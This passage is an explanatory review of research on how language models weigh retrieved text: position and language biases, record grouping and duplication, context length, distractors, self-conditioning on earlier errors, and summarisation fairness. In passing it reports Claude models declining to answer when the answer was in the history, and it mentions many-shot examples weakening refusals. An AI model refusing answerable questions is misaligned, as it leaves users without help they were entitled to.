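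Other arbitrary features can matter as much as position. In geography questions, the invented name "Zequarith" had only 0.08 times the odds of being chosen by Llama-3.1-8B that "Dralveth", also invented, had. Östling and Kurfalı swapped the languages of two conflicting sentences without changing their positions, and found that most models chose information in Russian less often than chance would predict. Models also tended to prefer information in the language of the question.

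A user may never learn that position or language determined the answer. In a preliminary test with 50 documents, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently identified the contradiction and typically refused to choose. But in the later experiment with two names in 25,000 words of news, GPT-5.2 gave just one name in 2,385 of 2,400 queries. That prompt asked for only the full name, and the reasoning models ran at their lowest reasoning effort. When Östling and Kurfalı removed the request for only a name in some tests, models reported more of the contradictions but still missed most of them.

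### The same words in one record or four

A search tool usually gives a model a list of records, each with a label and some text. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested whether the boundaries between records affect the answers to yes-or-no questions. They gave each model 160 words supporting one answer and two records supporting the other. The 160 words were either in one record or split into four 40-word records, always in the same order. They then compared the model's probabilities for the two answers.

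In one set of tests, all 160 words came from a single document. Dividing them into four records, which made one source look like four, raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10.27 to 32.66 percentage points. In another set, the words came from four documents, and merging them into one record so that they looked like a single source lowered that probability by 9.13 to 31.79 points.

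These two results come from making the same change to the input in opposite directions. In both cases, four records had more influence than one. In Qwen3-8B, the difference on web questions was 25.23 points when the words came from one document and 24.65 points when they came from four. The effect on the models was nearly the same whether or not the division matched the real sources.

But the four-record version also contained more text, because each extra record had its own identifier, headings and label for the side it supported. These added 43 to 63 tokens in total. Liu, Zhou and Wang therefore ran a matched control in which both versions had six slots with identical labels. Two slots held the opposing evidence. In one version, the 160 words filled one of the remaining four slots and left three empty. In the other, they were divided equally among all four. Spaces at the end gave the two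 inputs the same number of tokens.

The table shows how many percentage points four records added compared with one, on 138 questions with evidence from the web.

| Model | One source | Four sources | One source, matched slots | Four sources, matched slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.23 | 24.65 | 8.27 | 8.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.43 | 31.56 | 9.95 | 13.33 |
| Phi-4-mini | 10.27 | 10.10 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
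| Mistral-7B | 25.21 | 26.69 | 3.22 | 1.46 |

Across both sets of questions, the effects in the control ranged from 0.63 to 13.33 points. All 16 were positive, and 12 had confidence intervals entirely above zero. Boundaries therefore have their own effect, but most of the original difference probably came from the extra records and their labels. The control might underestimate the effect of boundaries, since the three empty slots still had labels for the side under test and may have counted as weak support. The larger original figures may be more relevant to a working search tool, because real records usually come with titles and other labels.

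In some models, adding exact copies of a document increased support for its answer almost as much as adding different documents. The researchers started with one document supporting an answer and two against it, then added either three copies of the supporting document or three different supporting documents. In Qwen3-8B, copies increased the share of web questions on which the model chose the supported answer by 31.88 percentage points, and different documents increased it by 40.76. In Phi-4-mini, the increases were 9.24 and 9.60 points. The gap was larger in Mistral-7B, where the increases were 37.14 and 53.44 points.

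### When dividing the text has the opposite effect

More records don't always have more influence. Liu, Zhou and Wang also invented 48 pairs of products and wrote four short texts in different genres about a product, based on the same three facts from one advertising brief. Using the matched slots, they compared one record with four. Four records added 18.46 points in Qwen3-8B, 9.66 in Qwen3-4B and 27.44 in Phi-4-mini, but subtracted 4.44 points in Mistral-7B.

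They repeated this with texts based on four separate sources: a laboratory test, a user panel, an endurance test and service records. Dividing the text now reduced its influence in Qwen3-8B by 4.25 points on average and increased it in the other three models by 3.02 to 15.73 points.

The average for Qwen3-8B obscures a large effect of order. Four records added 41.43 points in the original order and subtracted 49.92 in reverse. The confidence interval for the second figure is less than a tenth of a point wide. Such a uniform result across 48 pairs of products suggests that the model responded mainly to the layout of the texts and very little to their content.

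These reversals make it hard for a fixed rule, such as giving each record less weight, to correct for the number of records. The main effects are also less certain for larger models, because the boundary tests used only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The tests also covered only yes-or-no answers and choices between two products.

### What text can't reveal about its origin

To weight sources properly, a system needs information about which records share an origin. Liu, Zhou and Wang prove that text alone can't always provide it.

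Suppose two websites both contain the sentence "The closure would cost nearby shops £4 million a year." If the first site paid an economist for the estimate and the second copied the sentence, the two records should form one group. If each site paid its own economist, both economists arrived at the same figure, and the sites happened to report it in the same words, the records should form two groups.

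A program that reads only the text gets the same input in both worlds, so it must group the records the same way in both and will be wrong in one. Liu, Zhou and Wang show more generally that a rule can recover the correct groups with certainty only if no two possible worlds have the same text but different origins. A more capable model can't avoid this problem, because the information it needs isn't in its input.

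A system that can't tell whether a passage is a copy or an independent report should give the claim a probability between the values for those two cases, like the 81% in the earlier Bayesian example.

The proof rules out certainty, but a system can still make good guesses. Two independent writers might produce the same short sentence about a round number but are very unlikely to produce the same 80-token paragraph, so the five copies on the bridge page almost certainly have one origin.

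Rewritten copies are harder to recognise. Liu, Zhou and Wang tried several grouping methods on their product texts. Two methods that matched words treated every text from the same advertising brief as a separate source. A method that compared meaning grouped all of them correctly and kept the independent texts apart. However, the researchers had built these texts from templates, and the independent ones reported different kinds of facts. Real independent reports of the same event often say the same thing, so a method that compares meaning could easily mistake them for copies.

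The right grouping can also depend on the claim. Two reporters writing about the bridge might take the £4 million figure from the same press release but interview different shopkeepers. Their articles then count as one source for the figure and two for the shopkeepers' opinions. A system that assigns each article to a single group will miscount the sources for one of these.

### Chunks and syndicated articles

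If a search system splits documents into 300-token chunks, a 1,200-token article about the bridge could become four records, while a 300-token reply from the council would be only one. The article may then have more influence because it is longer, even if its evidence is no better. Chunk size can therefore affect how much weight each source gets.

Recombining all the chunks from one website into a single record would avoid this, but it could make the model give too little weight to independent evidence. For example, a newspaper's website might contain two independent investigations of the same claim. Position is another complication, because chunks from one article may appear in different places in the search results.

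Syndicated articles pose a similar problem, since one news agency report printed in five newspapers can become five records. Removing exact duplicates won't help much if each newspaper changes the headline and a few sentences. Keeping only one version would lose any reporting that another newspaper added.

Bylines, publication dates and links to the original report can help distinguish copying from independent work. But the system has to keep this information when it extracts the text, and it needs a way to check it, since the author of an untrusted page can invent a byline or claim that the research was original.

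## What do length, irrelevant text and the model's own earlier answers do?

Repeating a paragraph also makes the input longer, so some of the effects of repetition could come from length alone.

### Longer inputs for the same task

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on tasks that stayed the same while the input grew. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that shorter inputs work better. One test used 306 questions about earlier chats between a user and an assistant. The full chat history averaged about 113,000 tokens, and a version with only the relevant parts averaged about 300. Every model did significantly better with the short version. Reasoning improved both scores but didn't close the gap.

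The gap was largest for the Claude models, mainly because they often declined to answer. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates of a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, although it did.

The short version also removed misleading passages and the need to search, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. In another test, Chroma hid one sentence in a collection of essays or research papers and changed only the amount of text around it. Accuracy again fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the sentence was less similar to the question.

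A model can fail on a long input because it doesn't find the information or because it doesn't use what it finds. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, separated these causes by putting irrelevant tokens between the facts of a problem and the question. They also tested whether the model could recite both word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could recite both for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

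In one example problem, x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model calculated that x2 is 100, then answered that x3 couldn't be found because x2 was unknown.

Du and colleagues added three kinds of text: essays, spaces, and masked text. The model cannot attend to masked tokens, but they still take up position numbers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 added tokens.

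| Task | GPT-4o, spaces | Gemini 2.0, spaces | Llama-3.1-8B, masked | Mistral-7B, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 0.0 | 0.0 | −50.0 | −34.0 |
| School mathematics | −7.0 | +6.2 | −19.6 | −15.1 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | −1.0 | −3.9 | −21.1 | −11.8 |
| Programming | −3.1 | −1.8 | −50.0 | −7.9 |

The two commercial models lost much less in their test than the small open models did in theirs. Du and colleagues also report that Claude lost 67.6 points on MMLU, but their Claude figures are doubtful because two different tasks have identical results and the paper gives the model's version as both 3.5 and 3.7.

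### Is length itself the cause?

Liu (2026) argues in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that masking doesn't measure the effect of length. In Liu's test, the input contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends by asking for the river's code. Liu added neutral filler made of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. With 32,000 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code 96% to 99% of the time. When Liu masked the filler, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%, probably because masking creates long gaps in the position numbers and models don't encounter such gaps in training.

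Padding a prompt with spaces can also lower accuracy. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% with no added text, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral filler, and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of spaces.

Du and colleagues' results with masks and spaces are therefore weak evidence that length alone does harm. Their results with essays are more relevant to ordinary documents, though essays can also distract the model. About 7,000 tokens of essays reduced Llama's accuracy at summing listed numbers by roughly 60%. Liu's task only requires the model to copy a number, so length may do more harm when a model has to calculate with what it finds. Liu accepts that possibility, and did not test visible filler on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens.

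Tests of larger and newer models also give mixed results. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that 26 models lost a median of 10.4 percentage points as context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, though one lost nothing. Some of that loss may come from additional misleading content. *FronTalk* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled long contexts fairly well in a multi-turn programming test, while Claude 4 Sonnet improved when its context was cut, even to 10,000 tokens.

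In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that four flagship models gave up on long searches, or gave uncertain wrong answers, well before their context windows were full. The size of a model's window therefore doesn't show how well the model will use the text it accepts.

### Passages that resemble the answer

In research on long inputs, a distractor is usually a passage that is related to the question but doesn't answer it. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, kept the input at about 128,000 tokens and gradually replaced harmless filler with distractors from Wikipedia. Accuracy fell steeply at first and then leveled off. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the first 10% of distractors caused 58% of the total drop in accuracy. If every distractor did equal harm, that figure would be 10%.

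The attention formula suggests why. If distractors make up a share p of the surrounding passages, the attention on the passage with the answer is

attention(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)·a + p·b + c)

Here a is the total attention weight of the surrounding text if it is all filler, b is its weight if it is all distractors, and c is the weight of the instructions and question. All three are relative to the weight of the passage with the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gao and colleagues found that distractors' attention scores were on average 5.83 higher than filler's, so b is about e^5.83, or 340, times as large as a. At that ratio, distractors that make up 10% of the surrounding text receive 97% of the attention that goes to it, so adding more can't raise their share much.

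By the same logic, deleting most of the distractors may help very little. Gao and colleagues tested this with two inputs of 131,000 tokens. One was 80% distractors and 20% random Wikipedia passages, and the other had the opposite proportions. They removed distractors from the first and random passages from the second. As the inputs shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both. Removing distractors had a clear advantage only once almost none were left.

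This is also evidence that length matters. The second input kept about 26,000 tokens of distractors throughout, but accuracy improved. This seems to conflict with Liu's results, but random Wikipedia passages contain names and facts that may compete with the answer more than a list of numbers does.

*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tested distractors with only 20 short passages. Given only the passage containing the answer, Phi-2 gave exactly the right answer 52.5% of the time. Adding 19 closely related passages lowered this to 24.5%. Replacing 15 of them with less related passages of similar length raised it to 30.5%.

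The replacement recovered only 6 of the 28 points lost, but length didn't necessarily cause the rest of the loss. Four closely related passages remained, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a few such passages can cause most of the loss. The gain also depended on the setup; in Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was 4.5 points with 50-word passages and zero with 80-word ones.

### Distractors and contradictions

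Liu reports much larger losses from rival statements, which give a different code for the same thing. Liu defines the loss as the drop in the log-probability of the correct code compared with a short input:

loss = log p(correct | short input) − log p(correct | long input)

The table shows the average loss for Qwen2.5-1.5B in inputs of 2,048 tokens. The last row shows log(n + 1) for n rivals, the loss we would expect if the model split its probability equally between the conflicting codes.

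| Rival statements | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss | 0.03 | 1.37 | 2.24 | 2.48 | 2.71 | 3.26 | 3.45 |
| Equal division | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.79 | at least 1.95 |

Rivals clearly do more harm than neutral text, but this test isn't a fair measure of how well a model ignores irrelevant material. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and an otherwise identical sentence gives 7730, even a perfect reader would have to guess which is correct. The measured losses are higher than they would be if the model divided its probability equally among the codes, as we would expect if it often commits to one code for an arbitrary reason, such as its position.

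Statements about other things, such as the secret code of the mountain, did very little harm in inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, so the losses came much more from contradiction than from similar wording.

Liu also measured how much attention the correct statement received. In the shorter inputs, this attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss across five small models, while length explained 2% to 8%. Liu didn't change the attention directly, so this doesn't prove that lost attention caused the errors. When Gao and colleagues tried to sharpen a model's attention while it was answering, accuracy fell.

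Models also react differently to the same distractor. Chroma asked models what the best writing advice from a college classmate was, and added distractor sentences about advice from a professor or high-school classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The Claude models tended to say they couldn't find an answer, while the GPT models often gave a confident wrong one.

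For the bridge page, a few paragraphs with other estimates of lost trade would probably affect the £4 million claim more than many pages about parking permits would. But if one of those paragraphs gives the council's own estimate of £1 million, it is useful evidence, and a filter that removed every competing passage would make the summary worse.

### Worked examples

Developers often put worked examples in a prompt to show a model what they want. The model learns nothing permanently, but it continues the pattern. If every example question has a one-word answer, the next answer will probably be one word too. Similarly, if eight of ten example reviews are labeled "positive", the model becomes more likely to label the next one positive, whatever it contains.

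This can be understood as inference about what kind of text comes next. Suppose the odds that the next answer should be one word start at 1 to 99, and each example is three times as likely if that is the intended format as it would be otherwise. The odds rise to 81 to 99 (45%) after four examples and 243 to 99 (71%) after five. Real models don't follow this calculation exactly, and the effect eventually levels off, but more examples generally make a model more likely to follow the pattern.

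A model's earlier turns can also serve as examples. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) prompted models to reason step by step over many turns. When they deleted the reasoning from earlier turns and left only the answers, the models stopped reasoning. Many examples can also weaken a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests.

### The model's own errors

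Sinha and colleagues used a simple task to test whether a model's earlier errors make new ones more likely. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one of the words and has to add that word's number to a running total. The table shows an invented run with two errors.

| Turn | Word and number | Correct total | Model's total | Is the addition right? |
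|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | chair, 40 | 40 | 40 | Yes |
| 2 | river, −15 | 25 | 25 | Yes |
| 3 | plant, 22 | 47 | 57 | No |
| 4 | chair, 40 | 87 | 97 | Yes |
| 5 | river, −15 | 72 | 92 | No |

The total at turn 4 is wrong only because the model carried over its earlier mistake, so Sinha and colleagues count that turn as correct. They count turn 5 as an error because the model makes a new mistake there.

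A model that was right 99% of the time at every turn would complete 15 turns without an error 86% of the time (0.99^15 ≈ 0.86). Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn but completed 15 turns less than half the time, so its accuracy per turn fell as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, which they attribute to the longer context. Accuracy fell further when more of the earlier answers were wrong, an effect they call self-conditioning.

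Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 if their earlier answers were correct, but like smaller models, they got worse as the share of wrong answers rose. Greater size therefore removed most of the decline from length in this task, but not the decline from errors.

Reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3 models trained to think before answering, but prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not. The Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewards giving correct answers more than predicting likely continuations, or because the reasoning from earlier turns is no longer in the context, so the model approaches each turn afresh.

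Other remedies worked less well. Asking models to check their previous totals helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled the context window sooner. Removing old turns from the context also helped, but running totals suit this method unusually well because the model needs only the latest total.

### Errors in agent tasks

An agent is a system in which a model takes a series of actions, such as searching or running programs, and receives the results in its context. In one failed run on a simulated shopping site, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results until it could no longer succeed. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three agent tests and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't come up with a better action, so the resemblance doesn't show that self-conditioning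 caused these failures.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) gives more direct evidence for small models, which often repeat a tool call after seeing it fail. Some programs copy the failed call into the error message, so it appears twice in the context. This second copy made the model about twice as likely to repeat the call, while rewording the error message made almost no difference. The model was about 28 times as likely to repeat a call that had failed twice as one that had failed once, and about 56 times as likely to repeat one that had failed three times. Here the agent's own record contains the kind of repetition that a web page's author might add deliberately.

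Earlier mistakes can also help if the context shows how the agent fixed them. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error went on to recover from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of those of a different type. The earlier recovery may not explain the whole difference, because some types of error may be easier to fix.

Another risk of deleting errors from an agent's history is that their effects can remain outside it. If an agent has saved a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, removing the mistake from its history leaves the spreadsheet wrong and hides the reason. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that Sinha and colleagues' artificial histories had no outside world for an error to affect.

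### How to separate the causes

To test whether five copies of the bridge paragraph have more influence than one, a researcher needs a third input with one copy and four unrelated paragraphs. These should have the same lengths and positions as the extra copies. If p is the probability that the model gives the £4 million figure, the total effect then splits into two parts:

log p(five copies) − log p(one copy) = [log p(one copy + filler) − log p(one copy)] + [log p(five copies) − log p(one copy + filler)]

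The first bracket measures the effect of adding neutral text, and the second measures the effect of repetition at a fixed length. The result still depends on the neutral text used, so trying several kinds is safer.

Position is harder to separate from length, because adding text before a passage moves it further from the start and adding text after it moves it further from the question. Du and colleagues added text in both places, and accuracy fell even when the facts stayed right next to the question. Liu placed the correct statement at random depths, so no single position determined the average.

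A researcher can study the effect of a model's own errors by replacing correct earlier answers with wrong ones in the same format, as Sinha and colleagues did. This keeps the number of turns the same and the length almost the same.

The effect of context length is harder to isolate in agent tasks because longer tasks usually involve more steps as well as more text. *ProgramDistill* (2026) compared runs with similar context lengths and found that scores still fell as tasks required more dependent repairs, but those runs could have differed in other ways.

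*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) changed the length of agents' context by padding or compressing it. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the ordinary context, 33% with the padded one and 50% with the compressed one. The number of steps therefore seems to matter more than context length in this test. The result for compression is less clear, because shortening an agent's history can delete information that it needs later.

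## How well do summaries represent documents that repeat or contradict each other?

Documents often repeat or contradict each other even when nobody is trying to influence a model. Newspapers print the same agency report, reviewers disagree about a film, and hospital staff copy yesterday's notes into today's. *What's in a Summary?* (2021) examined hospital notes in which 23% of the sentences exactly matched an earlier one. A summariser can find every fact in such documents and still misrepresent them, because it also has to choose which facts to include and how much weight to give each.

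### Accuracy, coverage and proportion

A good summary contains only statements that its sources support. It covers the main distinct points, including any that only one source makes. Where the sources disagree, it shows roughly how opinion or evidence divides between the sides.

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) requires a debate summary to represent all speakers equally accurately, regardless of their party, their language or when they spoke. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) evaluates coverage by having human judges compare the share of unique positive opinions that a summary mentions with the share of unique negative ones. For example, a summary that mentions 80% of the negative opinions and 50% of the positive ones leans negative. This measure doesn't account for how many people hold each opinion.

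DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, treat proportion as a weighted average:

z = Σ α(j) · z(j) / Σ α(j), summed over all documents j

Here z(j) is the view in document j, such as 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, and α(j) is the document's weight. Shuffling the documents shouldn't change z, but removing most of the negative reviews should.

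### Ten reviews by four authors

The weights matter as soon as documents repeat. Suppose a shop's website displays ten reviews of a kettle. Seven are copies of one customer's positive review, one for each colour the kettle is sold in. The other three are negative reviews, each by a different customer.

| What the summariser counts | Positive | Negative | Resulting summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 7 | 3 | Most reviews are positive |
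| Authors | 1 | 3 | Most reviewers were disappointed |

The value of z is 0.7 if every text has a weight of 1, and 0.25 if each copy has a weight of 1/7. Only the second figure is useful to a reader who wants to know what customers think.

But seven customers might each have clicked the same suggested phrase, such as "Great value, would buy again". The seven texts would then represent seven people, and 0.7 would be right. Liu, Zhou and Wang proved that text alone can't always settle such questions. A summary can still be accurate if it mentions, for example, that seven of the ten reviews have identical wording.

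### Different kinds of disagreement

Representing views proportionally is a sensible standard for opinions, but not for every conflict. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses a dataset by Cattan and colleagues in which experts classified the Google results for 458 queries. The last column below shows what a good summary should do for each class.

| Relation between the results | Queries | What a summary should do |
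|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Give the shared answer once |
| Complementary information | 115 | Give each answer and explain when it applies |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Give the sides and their support |
| Outdated information | 62 | Give the current answer, even if most pages are old |
| Misinformation | 5 | Give the correct answer, even if most pages are wrong |

Counting sources is therefore appropriate for only about a quarter of these queries. The proportions may differ in ordinary searches, because these queries come from research datasets, some of which target disputed or changing facts.

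Summaries can also hide a conflict altogether. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses the term source blending for merging conflicting sources into a single unqualified conclusion. For example, one report might put the cost of the bridge closure at £4 million and another at £1 million, and the summary might give only one figure. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites earlier research in which 25% of questions retrieved contradictory evidence even though the questions were unambiguous, and other work in which models often ignored such conflicts and answered too confidently.

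### Changing the order and the mix

DeYoung and colleagues used film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes to test whether summaries reflect the proportion of positive reviews. The site's staff condense critics' reviews of each film into a short consensus, and the site publishes the percentage of reviews that are positive. The researchers gave models about 27 reviews per film and used a separate model to rate the sentiment of the summaries.

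To test the effect of order, they shuffled each film's reviews 100 times, or ten times for GPT-4 to save money. The summaries' sentiment should have stayed the same, but it varied considerably in most models. It varied less in GPT-4 than in most, and some of that variation may have come from randomness in choosing tokens.

To test how the balance of positive and negative reviews affects summaries, the researchers took films with mixed reviews and deleted the positive ones in steps of 10% until none were left. They did the same with the negative reviews. The summaries generally changed too little, and they tended to jump between clearly negative and clearly positive instead of following small changes in the reviews.

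The table shows R², the share of the variation in the reviews' overall sentiment that the summaries' sentiment accounts for. QT is an older system that selects representative sentences from the reviews.

| Summariser | Original reviews | Altered mix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| PRIMERA | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| QT | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Rotten Tomatoes staff | 0.70 | not tested |

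GPT-4 did best on the original reviews and worse than the other three on the altered ones. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised the original summaries in training, but they call this speculation. Their explanation is more plausible because the prompt included the film's title. GPT-4 could have relied on the film's reputation, which would match the original reviews but not the altered ones. The prompt also told GPT-4 to act as a professional critic and write an "opinionated summary", which may have encouraged it to take a side. A summariser told to be neutral might do better.

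The researchers ran a similar test on medical reviews, which combine the results of several clinical trials. They removed trials so that the overall finding should change from a significant effect to none, or the reverse. GPT-4's summaries matched the new finding 53% of the time, compared with 64% for the original sets of trials. These figures are rough because the program that judged whether a summary reported a significant effect was right for only 69% of the summaries written by people.

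DeYoung and colleagues also tried generating several summaries and keeping the one whose sentiment best matched the reviews. This raised PRIMERA's R² from 0.61 to 0.75 but barely changed GPT-4's. However, the method sets its target by counting positive texts, so on the kettle page it would favour a summary that was 70% positive.

### Tests with newer models

Few published studies seem to have repeated the mix test with current models. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) comes closest. It tested how well 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarised opinions from members of the US public on subjects such as tariffs. A small model trained on human ratings scored how well each summary captured each person's opinion, from 0 to 1.

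With 1,000 opinions as input, people who believed that most Americans disagreed with them got lower scores than everyone else. The gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for a question about how AI changes people's lives. Opinions with unusual content also scored lower, by 0.03 and 0.04 on average. When the researchers divided people into groups at random, the difference was at most 0.002.

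These gaps are small but not trivial, given that the overall scores of the best and worst models differed by only 0.07. They suggest incomplete coverage but don't show that the models got the proportions wrong, because a short summary can't include every rare opinion, and even a perfectly proportional one would capture common opinions better. The scoring model's scores also correlated only moderately with individual human ratings, at about 0.48.

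The people who felt they were in a minority overlapped by less than 10% with the people who had unusual opinions. One person who felt in the minority wrote that more data was needed to judge the tariffs, which many others also thought. The researchers suggest that summaries neglect such opinions because people express them less confidently or clearly. If so, an opinion can lose influence because of how it is worded, even if many people share it.

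Scores rose as the number of opinions increased from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

The study found no meaningful effect of the order of the opinions, but *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) found a small one. Ma had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 40 sets of three news articles about abortion (one supportive, one neutral and one opposed), with each set presented in all six possible orders. The prompt asked for a neutral overview that fairly represented all sides. The overview was closer in meaning to an article when that article came first, whatever its stance. Position explained 4% to 7% of the variation in similarity. Word overlap and factual consistency did not differ significantly by position.

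Ma's similarity score doesn't show whether the first article got more space, more favourable treatment or just the opening sentence. The two studies may be compatible. An effect visible with three articles could be much smaller for each opinion when there are hundreds of short ones. An average score for all opinions would also miss the effect if gains for the early ones cancelled losses for the late ones.

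### Which parts of a long input reach the summary

In *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023) traced summary content back to the source text in ten datasets. Human-written summaries often drew more on the start of the source, because writers tend to put important points there. Summaries from the six models drew on the start even more heavily. Within the text that fitted in a model's context window, the first and last 10% of sentences contributed much more than the rest.

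Ravaut and colleagues then replaced the middle three of five news articles with unrelated ones. GPT-3.5 kept 90% of its average score across five measures, and Llama-2-7B kept 78%. On the measure that checks for facts from the human-written summary, GPT-3.5's score fell by 17% and Llama-2-7B's by 35%. These drops suggest that the models used the middle articles, because replacing articles they ignored would have made almost no difference. Ravaut and colleagues instead conclude that models largely ignore the middle. The models may have kept much of their scores because news articles about the same event overlap, so a model can often get the same fact from the first or last one.

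A summary can also cover a document but describe it wrongly. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) separated these problems in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* by matching each summary sentence to the document that best supported it. Without this step, a fully accurate summary with one sentence about each of five documents would seem 20% faithful to each, because the other four sentences are about other documents.

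Wan and colleagues found that in four of six datasets, summaries were generally less faithful to documents in the middle than to those at the start or end. They then had GPT-4o summarise the same documents with the most relevant ones at the start, in the middle or at the end.

| Documents | Relevant ones first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (MultiNews) | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
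| Research abstracts (MultiXScience) | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Sections of arXiv papers | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Sections of medical papers (PubMed) | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| 100 documents (SummHay) | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The middle was the worst position for the relevant documents in only two of the five datasets, and the best in two others. The clearest effect was in the set of 100 documents, which averaged about 88,000 words. There, faithfulness was 21.9 points higher with the relevant documents at the end than at the start. Wan and colleagues suggest that models focus on the end of very long inputs.

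A later study, *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025), also found that Llama 3.1 gave better coverage to documents at the end of the input. Coverage of all documents improved when a program first selected a varied set of key points and the model wrote the summary from those. All these models are several generations old, so current ones may have weaker position biases in summarisation too.

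### Repeated passages in summarisation

Few studies directly test how models summarise duplicated documents. The closest is a small pilot by Jaaouine and King (2025), *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, which asked six open models to summarise eight abstracts about yeast. Some prompts repeated one or two of the abstract's sentences at the end. These sentences were chosen either at random or because they resembled the terms "result", "method" and "conclusion".

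Both kinds of repetition significantly increased the word overlap between the summary and the whole abstract. The models may have copied more, and the increase doesn't show that the repeated sentences gained emphasis at the expense of the others. Jaaouine and King used the random sentences to control for prompt length, but those sentences were repeated too, so the test doesn't separate the effect of repetition from that of length.

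*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) found that how often a type of information occurs in a genre doesn't by itself predict whether models keep it in short summaries. For example, most reports of clinical trials describe the study's design, but short summaries usually leave it out. This finding is about frequency across a genre, so it may not apply to a paragraph that occurs five times in one input.

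The question-answering experiments, in which repeated claims gained influence, therefore remain the best evidence, but they apply only partly to summaries. In most of them, the model had to choose between two answers. A summary can include both, so repetition might instead affect which claim comes first, how much space it gets, or whether it is attributed to "most reviewers" or "one reviewer". Writing a one-sentence summary is much closer to a forced choice, and repetition may well determine which claim gets left out.

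Removing repetition from documents before summarizing them can improve the summaries. *Diversity Enhances an LLM's Performance in RAG and Long-context Task* (2025) describes a program that selected relevant sentences from government reports and legal documents while avoiding sentences similar to those already selected. GPT-3.5's summaries then came closer to those written by experts. The method was especially useful for emails and logs full of repeated greetings and long web addresses.

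Such a program improves coverage but doesn't show how common each opinion is. On the kettle page, it would keep one positive review whether the seven texts came from one customer or seven. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) selects a small set of opinions that matches the distribution of the full set. If this method counted every text on the page, it would preserve the misleading ratio of seven to three.

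### Summarising in stages

When an input is too long for one pass, a program can summarise it in stages. In hierarchical summarisation, the model summarises each block of text x separately and then summarises the summaries:

y(i) = summary of x(i), for each block i

final summary = summary of y(1), y(2), …, y(k)

Summarizing in blocks changes how much weight each document gets, because a long document that fills ten blocks contributes ten summaries to the second stage. Suppose a council publishes a 15,000-word report in favour of closing the bridge, and four residents each write a 500-word letter against it. Each block holds up to 1,500 words, and all the block summaries are the same length.

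| Method | Summaries from the report | Summaries from the letters | Report's share of the final input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over the full text | none | none | 88% |
| Blocks that can contain several documents | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| Blocks that never cross documents | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| One summary per document | 1 | 4 | 20% |

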